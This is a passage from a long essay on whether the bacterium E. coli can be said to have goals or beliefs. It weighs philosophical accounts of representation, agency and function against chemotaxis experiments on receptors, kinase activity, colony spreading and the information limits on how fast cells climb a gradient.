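Sterelny is more reluctant to attribute goals than beliefs to animals. For Sterelny, a preference represents a state of the outside world that the animal wants to achieve, and lets it reason about how to get there. Many animals manage without preferences because they have drives, such as thirst, that reliably signal what the body lacks. The parts of an organism gain nothing by sending each other false signals, so evolution tends to make internal signals accurate. Spurrett replies that there are limits to how accurate they can become, and that any animal with belief-like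 states might also benefit from tracking the value of different outcomes. Neither argument gives much reason to attribute goals to the bacterium. Its kinase activity isn't even a drive, since it mainly reflects changes in the water and not what the cell needs.

Other philosophers set a much lower standard for representation. Artiga argues that many internal states of animals, plants and bacteria are genuine representations, including simple detectors that respond to one kind of stimulus. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* calls people who hold such views "liberals". Their opponents, the "chauvinists", talk of representation only when behavior doesn't depend on a specific stimulus. On a liberal view, the bacterium could easily represent its surroundings, but to have a goal it would also need to represent that goal.

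### Methylation, kinase activity and receptor proportions

The methylation level of *E. coli*, its kinase activity and the proportions of its different receptors might each represent something. To do so, a feature should stand for some state of the world and be able to misrepresent it. A feature that represents a goal should also stand for something that the cell is to bring about.

The methylation level is a plausible record of concentration. In the MeAsp example, the cell still had its extra methyl groups just after the concentration had fallen back to its starting level. If methylation stands for the present concentration, it was 10 percent too high at that moment, but if it stands for the concentration a few seconds earlier, it was correct. Methylation can probably misrepresent past concentrations too, because it responds to anything that changes kinase activity. Warming the water should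 raise methylation, just as adding attractant does.

But a record of the past is not a goal, even if the cell uses it to decide what to do next. A record should be updated when it doesn't match the world, whereas a system with a goal should change the world to match it. If the concentration no longer matches the methylation level, the cell changes its methylation instead of swimming back to the concentration it recorded.

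Kinase activity has a more direct effect on behavior. Spurrett mentions the term "pushmi-pullyu" for signals that both describe a situation and call for a response. High kinase activity could mean both "conditions are getting worse" and "tumble". Whether the descriptive half can be wrong again depends on how we read it. In the glutamate experiment, kinase activity was right if it meant the concentration was rising and wrong if it meant the cell was approaching a source. Philosophers discuss the same kind of ambiguity in bacteria that follow magnetic fields. The other half is an instruction, which could at least be part of a goal, but it specifies an action and not the outcome the action is for. The robot with the table likewise has an instruction for every junction but no representation of the office.

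Receptor proportions look most like preferences. When two attractants form opposing gradients, a cell with more receptors for one responds more strongly to it, all else being equal, so the proportions help determine which way the cell drifts. An observer could use them as weights in a utility function. But a balance with unequal arms also tips toward one side, and few people would say its arms represent a preference. The proportions may suit the cell's surroundings badly, but they don't describe those surroundings, so they can't be inaccurate. As far as anyone knows, the cell also doesn't use them to compare possible outcomes.

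### When internal states can count as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, take a position between requiring an explicit goal representation and ignoring a system's internals. They ask whether an observer who knows how a system works could consistently describe its internal states as beliefs and its outputs as rational choices. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. The agent receives signals that give partial information about a hidden state of the world, which changes over time and in response to the agent's actions. Rewards depend on the hidden state and the action.

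The observer begins by assigning a belief to every internal state *m* of the system. This belief gives a probability ψ(h | m) to each hidden state *h*. When the system receives an input *i* and moves to a new internal state *m′*, its new belief has to follow from the old one by Bayes' rule:

ψ(h′ | m′) = [sum over h of κ(h′, i | h, a) · ψ(h | m)] / [the same sum, added up over all h′]

Here *a* is the system's action in state *m*, and κ is the observer's model of how likely each new hidden state *h′* and input *i* are, given the old hidden state and the action. The system's actions also have to be optimal for its beliefs:

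a = π\*(ψ(m))

where π\* is the policy that earns the most reward over time, with later rewards counting less.

Biehl and Virgo give an example based on a decision problem from the 1970s. A machine stores a number between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. The machine takes one action if the number is below 0.1188 and another if it is above. Starting from 0.5, the number rises to 0.648 if the machine receives signal 1 and falls to 0.12, just above the threshold, if it receives signal 2. A second signal 2 lowers the number to about 0.105, and the machine switches actions. Each change in the number is exactly what Bayes' rule requires in that problem.

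The machine never detects rewards and doesn't have to store them. Its beliefs correspond to something inside it, but its goal is only part of the observer's description. A system can therefore meet these conditions without explicitly representing a goal. Its beliefs can also be false, because the definition requires only that they be consistent with the observer's model, which may be quite unlike the real world.

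For *E. coli*, the hidden state could be whether the cell is heading up or down a gradient. Its receptors and their methylation would have to encode a probability of heading down, and every change in concentration would have to update that probability exactly according to Bayes' rule. The cell would then have to choose the best action given that probability.

Random tumbling makes this impossible if we take the cell's actions to be runs and tumbles. When a running cell receives an input, its motors may or may not switch direction at random. The old belief and the input determine the new belief, so the cell has the same belief in either case. The optimal policy gives one action for each belief, but the cell sometimes runs and sometimes tumbles. (The argument doesn't apply to inputs that the cell supposedly considers impossible, since Bayes' rule then places no limits on the new belief.) An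 observer can avoid the problem by treating the motors as part of the surroundings and the tumble rate as the cell's action, because kinase activity sets that rate. So whether the bacterium can count as rational may depend on whether the observer treats its motors as part of the cell or part of its surroundings.

Random changes in methylation cause a similar problem. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) proves that if every state of a discrete-state system can follow every other state under every input, however unlikely some of these transitions are, an observer has to assign the same belief to all the states. Methyl groups come and go at random, so even a very large jump in methylation may have a tiny but nonzero chance of happening within a few seconds. Taken literally, this would leave the bacterium with no informative beliefs. Approximate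 updating might avoid this result, but Biehl and Virgo's definition requires exact updating.

A system that can be interpreted as having informative beliefs may allow too many such interpretations. One machine in the 2021 paper receives two kinds of signals and stores only the difference between their counts. An observer could interpret it as trying to work out which of two biased coins is producing the signals. If the coins land heads 60 and 40 percent of the time, a surplus of two heads gives a probability of 0.69 that it is the first coin. If they land heads 80 and 20 percent of the time, the same surplus gives 0.94. Nothing in the machine favors either interpretation, although Virgo, Biehl and McGregor suggest that a designer's intentions or a history of natural selection might.

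*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) makes attributing beliefs easier still. It revisits a 1970 claim by Conant and Ashby that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The 2025 paper counts a regulator as good if, from at least one set of starting conditions, the regulator and its surroundings stay within some acceptable range indefinitely. It proves that an observer can interpret any such regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings, which it updates as it receives information. These beliefs are lists of what is possible, without probabilities. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) similarly connects beliefs with what control engineers call an internal model.

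The theorem covers systems that regulate themselves, as *E. coli* does with its kinase activity. Suppose a simplified cell has no noise and an acceptable activity range of 0.4 to 0.6. By the formula for MeAsp, a cell with 1.98 methyl groups per receptor stays within this range if the MeAsp concentration is between about 0.092 and 0.109 mM. An observer could therefore interpret that methylation level as the belief that the concentration is between those two values, provided the concentration changes slowly enough for methylation to keep up.

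But the theorem allows beliefs to be trivial, so a regulator that ignores its surroundings can qualify. The observer also chooses the acceptable range, and therefore the goal. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues accept that the goals and beliefs they attribute belong to the observer as much as to the system.

### Kinase activity as a probability

Nakamura and Kobayashi (2020), in *A connection between bacterial chemotactic network and optimal filtering*, give a more specific reason to describe the bacterium's states as beliefs. Their model cell swims up or down a line along which the concentration grows exponentially, and it detects the concentration with some noise. They worked out how such a cell should estimate the probability *Z* that it is heading down:

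dZ/dt = −R(Z − p) + K · Z(1 − Z) · dY/dt

Here *Y* is the noisy signal, which rises when the concentration falls. The factor *K* sets how strongly the cell should respond to new evidence, and is larger when the gradient is steep or the noise is low. The first term gradually returns *Z* to *p*, the probability, without recent evidence, that the cell is heading down the gradient. Old evidence becomes less useful because the cell may have turned since, and *R* measures how often it turns.

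By leaving out the noise, Nakamura and Kobayashi could rewrite this equation in the same form as the standard model of the signaling pathway. They did so again with the policy in their 2021 paper. Kinase activity takes the place of *Z*, so an activity of 0.39 would mean a 39 percent probability of heading down. Methylation takes the place of the term that returns this probability to *p*.

With two fitted constants, the equation also matches the measured curve for methylation speed. The fitted value of *p* was about 0.28, which they interpret as the cell expecting to be heading up the gradient most of the time.

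The timing fits much worse. Nakamura and Kobayashi estimated *R* at about 0.034 per second from the fit but at between 0.3 and 1 from measured tumbling. With the lower value, the equations describe a cell that keeps an upward heading for about 105 seconds on average and a downward one for about 41. They suggest that *E. coli* may tumble less in its natural surroundings than in the liquids most experimenters use. They also note that receptors may work in larger groups than the six they assumed, but even groups of 20, the top of the range they mention, would raise *R* to only about 0.11. Finally, they suggest that evolution may have optimized the network's structure but not the exact values of its constants.

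This mismatch is evidence against the claim that *E. coli* estimates its direction optimally. It doesn't rule out attributing beliefs to the bacterium in Biehl and Virgo's sense, because an observer could say that it falsely believes it seldom turns. Their definition therefore requires little for something to count as a belief. Nakamura and Kobayashi's case is stronger because the same equation also predicts a measured curve.

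Even if kinase activity is a belief, it is about where the cell is heading, not where it should go. A cell trying to get away from the attractant could use the same estimate if it tumbled more when *Z* was low instead of high. *E. coli* climbs the gradient because of the fixed link between CheY and the motors, and this link contains no description of any outcome.

### Automaton or thinker?

The philosopher Fermin Fulda thinks that the representational view sets the wrong requirement for having a goal. In *Bacteria Cognition and Natural Agency* (2013), he traces the view to two "Cartesian" assumptions. One is that a system can have a goal only if it represents that goal and the means of reaching it. The other is that representing things requires a particular kind of internal organization, such as a computer's, which a system either has or lacks. Fulda argues that these assumptions together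 force us to treat bacteria either as mere automata or as thinkers. Bacteria seem more flexible than automata, but they can't do much of what thinkers can.

Fulda proposes that having a goal is the whole organism's capacity to respond reliably to opportunities to attain it. This capacity comes in degrees and doesn't depend on any particular mechanism. All natural agents have biological goals, so they have to meet the demands of survival and reproduction. Cognitive agents can also pursue goals that aren't biological. By this standard, *E. coli* is an agent, but not a cognitive one.

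The dilemma seems avoidable even for someone who thinks goals require representations. Sterelny's robust tracking and response breadth both come in degrees, so there are many possible cases between a cockroach's escape reflex and human planning. One can also deny that the bacterium has a goal without claiming it is no more flexible than a clock. And we can't use Fulda's definition alone to work out what an organism's goals are, since it explains opportunities in terms of goals the organism already has.

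A more serious difficulty is that an organism's capacity to respond well in familiar surroundings is little evidence of how it will respond in unfamiliar ones. In the thought experiment with the undetectable poison, an observer who knew only that *E. coli* reliably does what helps it survive would expect it to avoid the poisoned aspartate. Someone who knew the signaling pathway would expect it to approach. Fulda could reply that the account is meant to identify which things are agents, and that predicting behavior in a laboratory trap is a job for biochemistry.

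This example favors looking inside, but it doesn't show that a goal representation must be there. The prediction about the poison comes from receptors, enzymes and motors, and we can likewise use the mail robot's table to predict exactly what it will do at a closed corridor. A goal representation becomes more useful as systems get larger. Anyone who knows the other robot's map and the location of the office can predict its route around any number of barriers without following each calculation. Trained neural networks are far too large for anyone to read like a table, which is one reason researchers probe them for internal representations of goals.

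## Which goal the bacterium would have: food, a chemical signal, new territory or fitness

Someone who grants that *E. coli* has a goal still has to say which one. The cell might be seeking food, the attractant itself, or a certain level of kinase activity. Its swimming also carries the population into new territory and affects how many descendants the cell leaves. In a natural gradient of aspartate, many of these outcomes occur together, so watching a cell climb the gradient doesn't show which one is its goal. They occur separately only in unusual conditions, quite a few of which experimenters have created.

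### Food

Before the 1960s, many biologists assumed that a chemical attracts bacteria because it benefits them. In *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Hazelbauer (2012) recounts how the biochemist Julius Adler refuted this idea in a 1969 paper. Adler's laboratory used a version of the glass-tube test from the 1880s. The tube held one microliter of a chemical solution, and the experimenters grew the bacteria that swam into it on a plate to count them.

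Adler focused on the sugar galactose and found two ways to separate detecting it from using it. Chemicals that resemble galactose but that *E. coli* can't break down still attracted the cells. Galactose itself still attracted mutants that couldn't break it down, and even mutants that couldn't concentrate it inside themselves. These cells got little or no benefit from the sugar, so its benefit can't explain their responses. The National Academy of Sciences' *Julius Adler* (2025), a memoir also by Hazelbauer, counts five kinds of data in the 1969 paper, which together showed that the receptors work independently of how the cell takes up or digests a chemical. MeAsp is further evidence of this, since it attracts the cells but isn't food.

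One could reply that these chemicals fool the bacterium, as a sweetener fools someone who wants sugar. The reply is reasonable if attractants are usually nutritious and the exceptions are rare. Keegstra, Carrara and Stocker (2022), in *The ecological roles of bacterial chemotaxis*, checked this using measurements from the 1970s. For a range of sugars, they compared how fast *E. coli* grows on each with how sensitive the cells are to it. They defined sensitivity as

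S = −log(lowest concentration that attracts cells)

so a chemical that attracts cells at a tenth of the concentration scores one point higher. They found no clear correlation between sensitivity and growth. The amino acids aspartate and serine attract *E. coli* more strongly than any sugar does, although the cells grow poorly on either one alone. Some sugars do fit the food hypothesis better, because the cell also senses them through the system that carries them inside, and intake through that system correlates with nutritional value.

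The missing correlation is weaker evidence against food as the goal than it seems, because the growth rates come from cells that had only one source of carbon, while cells in nature often have several. When *E. coli* has a mixture, it takes up serine and aspartate first, and adding either to glucose speeds up growth by 10 to 20 percent. Amino acids might also be a sign of other food nearby, but if the cell is following a sign of food, it is unclear why its goal should be the food and not the sign.

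### The attractant and its effects inside the cell

Perhaps, then, the goal is the attractant itself, or its binding to the receptors. Adler's group tested for shared receptors with "jamming" experiments. They put a high, uniform concentration of one chemical in the water and checked whether cells still followed a gradient of another. If both chemicals act on the same receptor, the gradient becomes hard to detect, although the second chemical is as nutritious as ever. This separates food from receptor binding, but it doesn't show which of them is the goal, because a cell seeking food would also fail to follow a gradient it couldn't detect.

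Receptor binding also has a problem as a candidate for the goal, because a normal cell approaches some chemicals that act on a given receptor and avoids others. The philosopher Hugh Desmond lists the main examples for *E. coli* in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*. Serine attracts the cells through the receptor Tsr, and leucine repels them through the same one. Aspartate attracts them through Tar, and metal ions repel them through it. The attractants all lower kinase activity. The cells with reversed receptors also swam in the direction that lowered it, which for them was away from MeAsp.

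The cell's goal might be to keep kinase activity at its usual level, a\*, or to lower it. The first is hard to reconcile with swimming up a gradient, since kinase activity stays near a\* without help from swimming and settles below it during a climb. *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races* also reports an experiment in which a constant background of serine prevented kinase activity from returning fully to a\* after a change in aspartate, yet the cells climbed aspartate gradients faster. They should have climbed worse if swimming served to hold kinase activity at a\*.

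Lower kinase activity could be the bacterium's goal even though the cell's own methylation soon raises the activity again, since people also pursue pleasures that wear off. An experimenter could separate this goal from the attractant by lowering kinase activity some other way, such as by warming the cell. *E. coli* normally swims toward warmth as well as toward aspartate, so low kinase activity accounts for more of its behavior than any single chemical does.

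This breadth may not be strong evidence that kinase activity is the goal. Every attractant and repellent has to act through the kinase, just as everything a person pursues has some effect on the brain, and few people conclude that a hungry person's real goal is a pattern of brain activity. MEG doesn't settle the question either, because its bias toward nearby outcomes favors the concentrations around the cell over kinase activity, growth and offspring.

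### New territory

A colony in soft agar can spread without chemotaxis, though much more slowly, as *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* points out. If the cells only multiply and swim at random, the edge of the colony advances at

v = 2√(Dλ)

where D measures how fast an undirected cell spreads out and λ is the growth rate. With D at 130 square micrometers per second, the earlier estimate for a cell in liquid, and a population that doubles every hour, v is about 1.1 millimeters per hour.

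Cremer, Honda and colleagues (2019), in *Chemotaxis as a navigation strategy to boost range expansion*, measured how much chemotaxis speeds up a colony's spread. They put a drop of *E. coli* in the middle of a soft agar plate with plenty of glycerol, which the cells eat but don't swim toward. They also added the attractant aspartate, at 1/400 of the glycerol's concentration. The edge of the colony advanced at about 3.2 millimeters per hour, much faster than without aspartate, although the aspartate hardly changed how fast the cells grew.

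As in other colonies on soft agar, the cells at the edge created the gradient they followed, here by eating the aspartate. Some of these cells fell behind by chance, and their descendants filled the area behind the edge, where there was still plenty of glycerol.

Cremer and colleagues used a mutant without Tar to test whether the colony was benefiting from aspartate as food. The mutant had the same aspartate available but couldn't sense it, and it spread slowly. Its population gained nothing from the added aspartate. Glucose is both a food and an attractant, but colonies with only glucose also spread slowly until the experimenters added some aspartate. Too much aspartate removed the advantage, which would be odd if the cells were trying to get as much of it as possible. Cremer and colleagues conclude that the cells use aspartate as a cue for navigation.

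This is good evidence that chemotaxis helps a population to spread, but it doesn't show that spreading is each cell's goal. If a cell's goal were new territory, it should have headed outward on the plates without aspartate, which had just as much empty space and glycerol. Instead, the colony spread only as fast as growth and random swimming allowed. A more direct way to separate the goal of new territory from that of following aspartate would be to put a source of aspartate in a crowded part of a plate, next to an empty part with plenty of food. The known mechanism suggests that the cells would swim toward the aspartate despite the crowding.

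Cremer and colleagues also credit the population with "foresight" because it moves on well before food runs out. The cells at the edge leave because the aspartate runs out first, and they would leave just as promptly if there were no food farther out, so they need no foresight.

### Descendants

The remaining candidate is reproduction, or fitness. To separate it from the others, an experimenter has to make swimming bad for reproduction. This is easy because swimming uses a lot of the cell's resources. Keegstra and colleagues estimate that the proteins for swimming and chemotaxis make up 2 to 4 percent of all the protein in an *E. coli* cell.

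Their review describes an experiment that grew normal cells together with mutants that could neither swim nor sense gradients. In well-mixed liquid, where there is no gradient to climb, the mutants outcompeted the normal cells on every carbon source. When the experimenters added a bead that slowly released amino acids, creating gradients, the normal cells won, but only if the main carbon source supported a growth rate below 0.6 per hour (a doubling time of more than about 70 minutes). On richer carbon sources, the mutants still won.

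In some conditions, *E. coli* keeps building and running its flagella even though it would leave more descendants without them. Keegstra and colleagues reason that if the cell makes roughly the best amount of the proteins for swimming, then swimming must have some further benefit to fitness in nature. The cell might be preparing for a shortage, since it needs about an hour to build flagella, or it might be using amino acids to find better places to live. Either may well be true, but this reasoning assumes that the bacterium's behavior serves its fitness, so it can't also be evidence that fitness is the bacterium's goal.

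One can offer similar explanations for other odd attractions. *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium, swims toward ethanol at concentrations that slow its growth, perhaps because ethanol leads it to microbes that it kills as prey. *Helicobacter pylori*, which infects the stomach, swims toward bleach. Immune cells produce bleach, so it may indicate inflamed tissue. With some ingenuity, one can explain almost any attraction by how it helps the bacterium reproduce. Testing such an explanation requires counting descendants in conditions similar to the bacterium's natural surroundings, which is much harder than counting cells in a glass tube.

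Reproduction and spreading can also conflict. Keegstra and colleagues report that, after 50 rounds of laboratory selection for different speeds of expansion, the fastest strains didn't always win when they competed for a limited area. The best speed was proportional to the size of the area times the growth rate, so a fast strain can lose to a slower one in a small area.

### What selection favored

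None of these experiments identifies a single goal, and some philosophers think the goal depends on the behavior's history. In the 1970s, Larry Wright proposed that an organism does something for the sake of an outcome if doing it tends to bring about that outcome and the organism does it because of that tendency. *E. coli* seems to meet both conditions. Climbing aspartate gradients tends to have some benefit, and today's cells climb them because ancestors that did so left more descendants. Ruth Millikan developed a related account in the 1980s, in which the purpose of a biological mechanism is whatever its earlier versions did that explains why organisms still have it.

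This account explains how a behavior can have a goal that it fails to reach. Most sperm never reach an egg, but reaching one is still the purpose of their swimming, because the few that succeeded are the reason sperm swim. Similarly, a cell could climb a gradient of MeAsp and gain nothing, yet still be swimming for whatever benefited its ancestors. The account also excludes the marble in the bowl, because no benefit to earlier marbles explains why marbles roll downhill.

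But chemotaxis may have helped those ancestors in several ways, such as by bringing them food or carrying them into new territory, and the relative importance of these benefits may have differed between receptors. Nobody has a record of which benefit mattered most. Even a complete record might not settle which goal the bacterium has, as an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske shows.

### Magnetic north or oxygen-poor water?

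In 1986, Dretske discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which turn the cell like a compass needle. In the Northern Hemisphere, the earth's magnetic field lines slope down toward the north. A bacterium that swims north along them also swims down, away from surface water with enough oxygen to harm it. If someone holds a bar magnet above the water, the bacteria follow it up into the oxygen.

These bacteria have succeeded if their goal is to go where the magnetic field points, but failed if it is to reach oxygen-poor water. Natural selection doesn't seem to determine which goal they have, because the ancestors that survived reached oxygen-poor water by following the field, and any explanation of their survival has to mention both.

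Millikan chose oxygen-poor water as the goal. She thought the goal depends on what the rest of the cell needed from the magnets' signal, and swimming north helped the bacterium's ancestors only when it led them away from oxygen. Other philosophers choose the magnetic field, because the magnets respond only to that. Dretske saw no good reason to prefer either answer for an organism with only one way to detect where it should go. He thought there would be a reason if the organism could find the same thing in several ways and learn new ones. Biologists have since learned that many magnetic bacteria also sense oxygen directly and use the field mainly to keep to a vertical path. For those species, oxygen-poor water is the better answer, because two separate mechanisms work together to reach it.

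*E. coli* has several kinds of receptors, so one could look for whatever their attractants have in common. As the measurements of sensitivity and growth suggest, this isn't nutritional value, at least in any simple way. Someone who goes by what the receptors detect would say that the cell seeks aspartate, or more exactly anything that acts on Tar as aspartate does. A cell that climbs a gradient of MeAsp has then achieved its goal. Millikan's approach gives a different answer, but it depends on which benefit explains why the cells have Tar. If the benefit was food, the aspartate had to be nutritious or lead to something that was. If it was new territory, the aspartate only had to be something that a growing colony uses up. (AI researchers face a similar ambiguity when an agent learns to follow a cue in place of the intended target.)

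### Does a selected goal make the bacterium an agent?

Desmond accepts that selection can give behavior a goal, but denies that this makes the organism an agent, because an agent must cause its own behavior. If natural selection has fixed in advance what a cell does in response to each signal, then selection is the real cause, and the cell is no more an agent than a robot lawnmower. Desmond writes the behavior as a function of everything the organism senses, B = f(Γ), and asks what explains *f*. If natural selection does, agency adds nothing to the explanation.

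Desmond looks for agency where inherited goals conflict. For example, a grazing gazelle that sees a lion approach can't both feed and flee. It has inherited a tendency to do each, but Desmond thinks that selection may not have settled which one wins in exactly this situation. If it hasn't, the gazelle has to settle the conflict itself. Desmond calls this deliberation and compares it with a judge weighing all the details of a case before choosing a sentence. A judge who follows a table of fixed sentence reductions, such as 25 percent for three mitigating factors, is only calculating, because whoever wrote the table has already done the deliberating.

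Desmond models this process on symmetry breaking in physics. As hot iron cools, its atoms line up in one direction, although the laws of physics don't favor that direction. A rock balanced on a ledge also has to fall one way or another, but Desmond doesn't count it as an agent, because Newton's laws determine how it responds to the wind. It's hard to see why physics should rule out agency for a rock but not for a gazelle. Desmond answers that an explanation in terms of agency has to compete with whatever else might account for the behavior, which for an organism is natural selection.

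Desmond also argues that no list of commands could cover behavior under uncertainty. Computer scientists have proved that decision problems with partial information (POMDPs, which Biehl and Virgo used to define beliefs) are undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves all of them. But this result is about finding the best policy. A system can follow a very simple policy in such a problem, as *E. coli* appears to do whenever it swims.

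### Are competing receptors making a decision?

Desmond suggests that *E. coli* may face conflicts like the gazelle's, since its receptors can steer it in different directions. A single chemical can cause such a conflict. *Chemotaxis of Escherichia coli to major hormones and polyamines* tested cells that had only one of the two main receptors, Tar and Tsr, instead of both as in a normal cell. Norepinephrine, a hormone present in the gut, attracted the cells with only Tar and repelled the cells with only Tsr.

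*Responses of Escherichia coli bacteria to two opposing chemoattractant gradients* describes an experiment that placed cells between opposing, equally potent gradients of two attractants, MeAsp, which acts on the receptor Tar, and serine, which acts on the receptor Tsr. Which way the cells went depended on their ratio of Tar to Tsr, which in turn depended on the density of the culture they had grown in.

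A simplified calculation shows how such a conflict plays out inside a cell. Suppose the receptors work in groups of six, and each receptor responds to the percentage change in its own attractant. If the cell has adapted to a kinase activity of 0.5, then after a short swim

a = 1 / (1 + exp[n₁x₁ + n₂x₂])

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of Tar and Tsr receptors in the group, and x₁ and x₂ are the changes in the logarithms of the MeAsp and serine concentrations. Suppose also that a swim toward the serine raises its concentration by 10 percent and lowers that of MeAsp by the same factor, and that a swim the other way does the reverse.

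| Tar and Tsr receptors in the group | Kinase activity after a swim toward serine | Kinase activity after a swim toward MeAsp | Direction of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Toward serine |
| 3 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| 4 and 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Toward MeAsp |

Real receptor groups are more complicated, but *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races* mentions that measurements of kinase activity in mixtures of attractants agree with models of this general type.

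With unequal numbers of receptors, the group adds up the two signals, as the judge with the table does, and the sum determines whether the cell tumbles more or less. With equal numbers, the signals cancel out. This is the symmetry Desmond is looking for, but the cell does nothing to break it. It runs and tumbles as it would in a uniform liquid, and chance determines where it ends up. Desmond explicitly excludes such cases, because a choice that no sensory input decides is only noise. So by Desmond's standards, the cell in this calculation never deliberates.

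Adding up signals can produce behavior that looks like a deliberate compromise. Normal cells can gather at an intermediate temperature, but *Mechanism of bidirectional thermotaxis in Escherichia coli* found no such preferred temperature in cells with only the Tar receptor or only the Tsr receptor. When these cells had adapted to enough of their attractant, their response to warmth reversed across the whole temperature range. The preferred temperature comes from the two receptors working together, not from a target temperature built into either one.

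Desmond doesn't claim to have shown that *E. coli* deliberates. The case rests partly on a report that bacteria pause when signals compete, for which Desmond cites a 1990 paper on pauses and speed changes in the flagellar motor. A motor might pause for many reasons. The pauses would be relevant if they were more common when two gradients oppose each other than in either gradient alone. Even then, one would have to show that a pause affects which way the cell goes.

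Desmond also points out that the arrangement of receptors may be peculiar to each cell, in which case selection hasn't determined exactly how that cell will respond. But this doesn't mean the cell decides its response, just as a kitchen scale with a slightly bent spring doesn't decide its readings, even though its designer never chose them. The link between receptor ratio and culture density also suggests that some of the variation follows a rule that selection could have shaped.

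A population's behavior is also easier to predict than a single cell's. *A mathematical model for Escherichia coli chemotaxis to competing stimuli* (2021) correctly predicted that a population between an attractant and a repellent would change direction when the repellent concentration doubled. Desmond could accept this result, since the deliberation model is about individual cells. To test that model, an experimenter could count the receptors in single cells, track each cell between opposing gradients, and calculate how much random tumbling alone should make their paths vary. If the paths varied no more than that, the variation could be explained without a decision.

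## Whether having a goal is a fact or a way of describing

Suppose two biologists have the same complete record of one *E. coli* cell, including its kinase activity and every run and tumble. One concludes that the cell pursues its goal about as well as it can, and the other concludes that it does so badly. At least one of them is wrong if pursuing a goal well is a plain fact about the cell, but both could be right if it is partly a way of describing the cell. Two papers by largely the same researchers come close to such a case.

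### A hundredth of a bit per second

In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) asked how fast a cell could climb a gradient, given how much it learns about that gradient. They measured learning in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, such as whether the cell is heading up or down the gradient. A hint that gives the right answer 56 percent of the time carries about a hundredth of a bit.

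To know its direction before every tumble, a cell would need about one bit per run, or roughly one per second. It can climb with far less, because small advantages add up over many runs. Mattingly and colleagues derived an upper limit for shallow gradients:

v/v₀ ≤ F × √(I · ln 2 / (12D))

Here *v* is the climbing speed, *v₀* the swimming speed and *I* the information in bits per second. *D* measures how quickly collisions with water molecules turn the cell. *F* lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how the cell swims, such as how often it tumbles and how much a tumble changes its direction. For a typical cell, *F* was 0.531. Because of the square root, four times as much information only doubles the top climbing speed.

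*I* is hard to measure in a swimming cell because the cell's own movement produces the signal. Even a cell that ignored the attractant would meet rising concentrations whenever it swam up the gradient, so its movements and the concentration would be correlated. The researchers therefore made three separate sets of measurements. They tracked cells in uniform MeAsp to learn how the concentration would vary along such paths in a gradient. They stuck other cells to glass, raised and lowered the concentration by 10 percent ten times each, and recorded the kinase response in 442 cells. They also recorded how much kinase activity fluctuates at a constant concentration in 262 cells. Together, these measurements show how much information kinase activity carries about changes in concentration.

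Finally, they measured how fast cells climbed in four gradients, collecting more than 100,000 seconds of tracks in each. The table uses the constants they fitted to these data. Speeds are percentages of the swimming speed, which was 22.6 micrometers per second.

| MeAsp at the two ends of a 1-millimeter channel (mM) | Information (bits per second) | Speed of the climb | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
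| 0.100 and 0.1105 | 0.002 | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 0.100 and 0.1221 | 0.009 | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| 0.100 and 0.1350 | 0.020 | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.100 and 0.1492 | 0.035 | 7.6% | 11.5% |

The cells climbed at about 66 percent of the limit, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. This is impressive, since no real cell could reach 100 percent. To do so, it would have to respond to the rate of change at each instant, but a cell has to collect molecules for a while before it can detect any change.

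The 66 percent is relative to a limit calculated for the cell's existing swimming habits. If *F* were at its maximum of 1, the limit would nearly double and the same cells would reach only about 35 percent of it. Mattingly and colleagues calculate that the ideal swimmer tumbles less often than a typical *E. coli*. They add that frequent tumbling may be better in soft agar, so the ideal habits may depend on the surroundings.

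### A hundredth of the available information

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, asked why the cells don't learn more. Physics sets a ceiling, because molecules of attractant reach the receptors at random. In 1 micromolar aspartate (a thousandth of a millimolar), about 120,000 molecules per second reach the patch of receptors, which they treat as a disk with a radius of 60 nanometers. An ideal cell would register every arrival and use the whole series to estimate how fast the concentration is changing. In a shallow gradient, it would gain about

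I = r g² σ² τ² / (2 ln 2)

bits per second. Here *r* is the number of arrivals per second, *g* the steepness of the gradient, σ² the variance of the cell's velocity along the gradient, and τ the time for which it roughly keeps its direction, about 1.2 seconds. If the concentration of aspartate is around 1 micromolar and rises by 5 percent per millimeter, the ideal cell gains about 0.045 bits per second.

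The researchers repeated their measurements on swimming cells and on cells stuck to glass, this time with aspartate at 0.1, 1 and 10 micromolar. At each concentration they ran the swimming experiment four times, recording at least 27,000 seconds of tracks in total, and each kinase experiment at least three times. The ratio of real to ideal information was highest at 1 micromolar, at 1.4 percent (standard error 0.2 percentage points). In the example above, a typical cell would therefore gain about 0.0006 bits per second.

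In the steepest gradient the researchers considered, the ratio rose to about 10 percent because the signal was so strong that an ideal cell had little left to learn, and even a poor sensor did fairly well. The cells still weren't good at counting molecules. The researchers also estimated that the best-informed 5 percent of cells come about five times closer to the physical limit than a typical cell. This estimate is rougher because they had to combine measurements made on different cells.

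Since speed depends on the square root of information, a typical cell should climb a shallow gradient about 12 percent as fast as an ideal cell with the same swimming habits, and the steepest gradient about 32 percent as fast. Simulations agreed well with the square-root rule. In *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*, Kamino (2026) attributes the lost information to noise inside the cell.

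The results of the two papers can't simply be multiplied. The first paper counted all the information kinase activity carries about past changes in concentration, while the second counted only the information about the present change. The papers also used different attractants, but these differences are small compared with a hundredfold gap.

### Efficient or wasteful?

A bacterium that is often wrong about its direction can still climb a gradient on average. Mattingly and colleagues therefore reject Berg and Purcell's assumption that a cell has to detect the change in concentration within a single run. Their simulated *E. coli* cells climbed with a signal-to-noise ratio about 36 times lower than Berg and Purcell's argument requires. Real runs are slightly longer than the argument requires, which led most specialists to think for nearly 50 years that *E. coli* senses about as well as physics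 allows.

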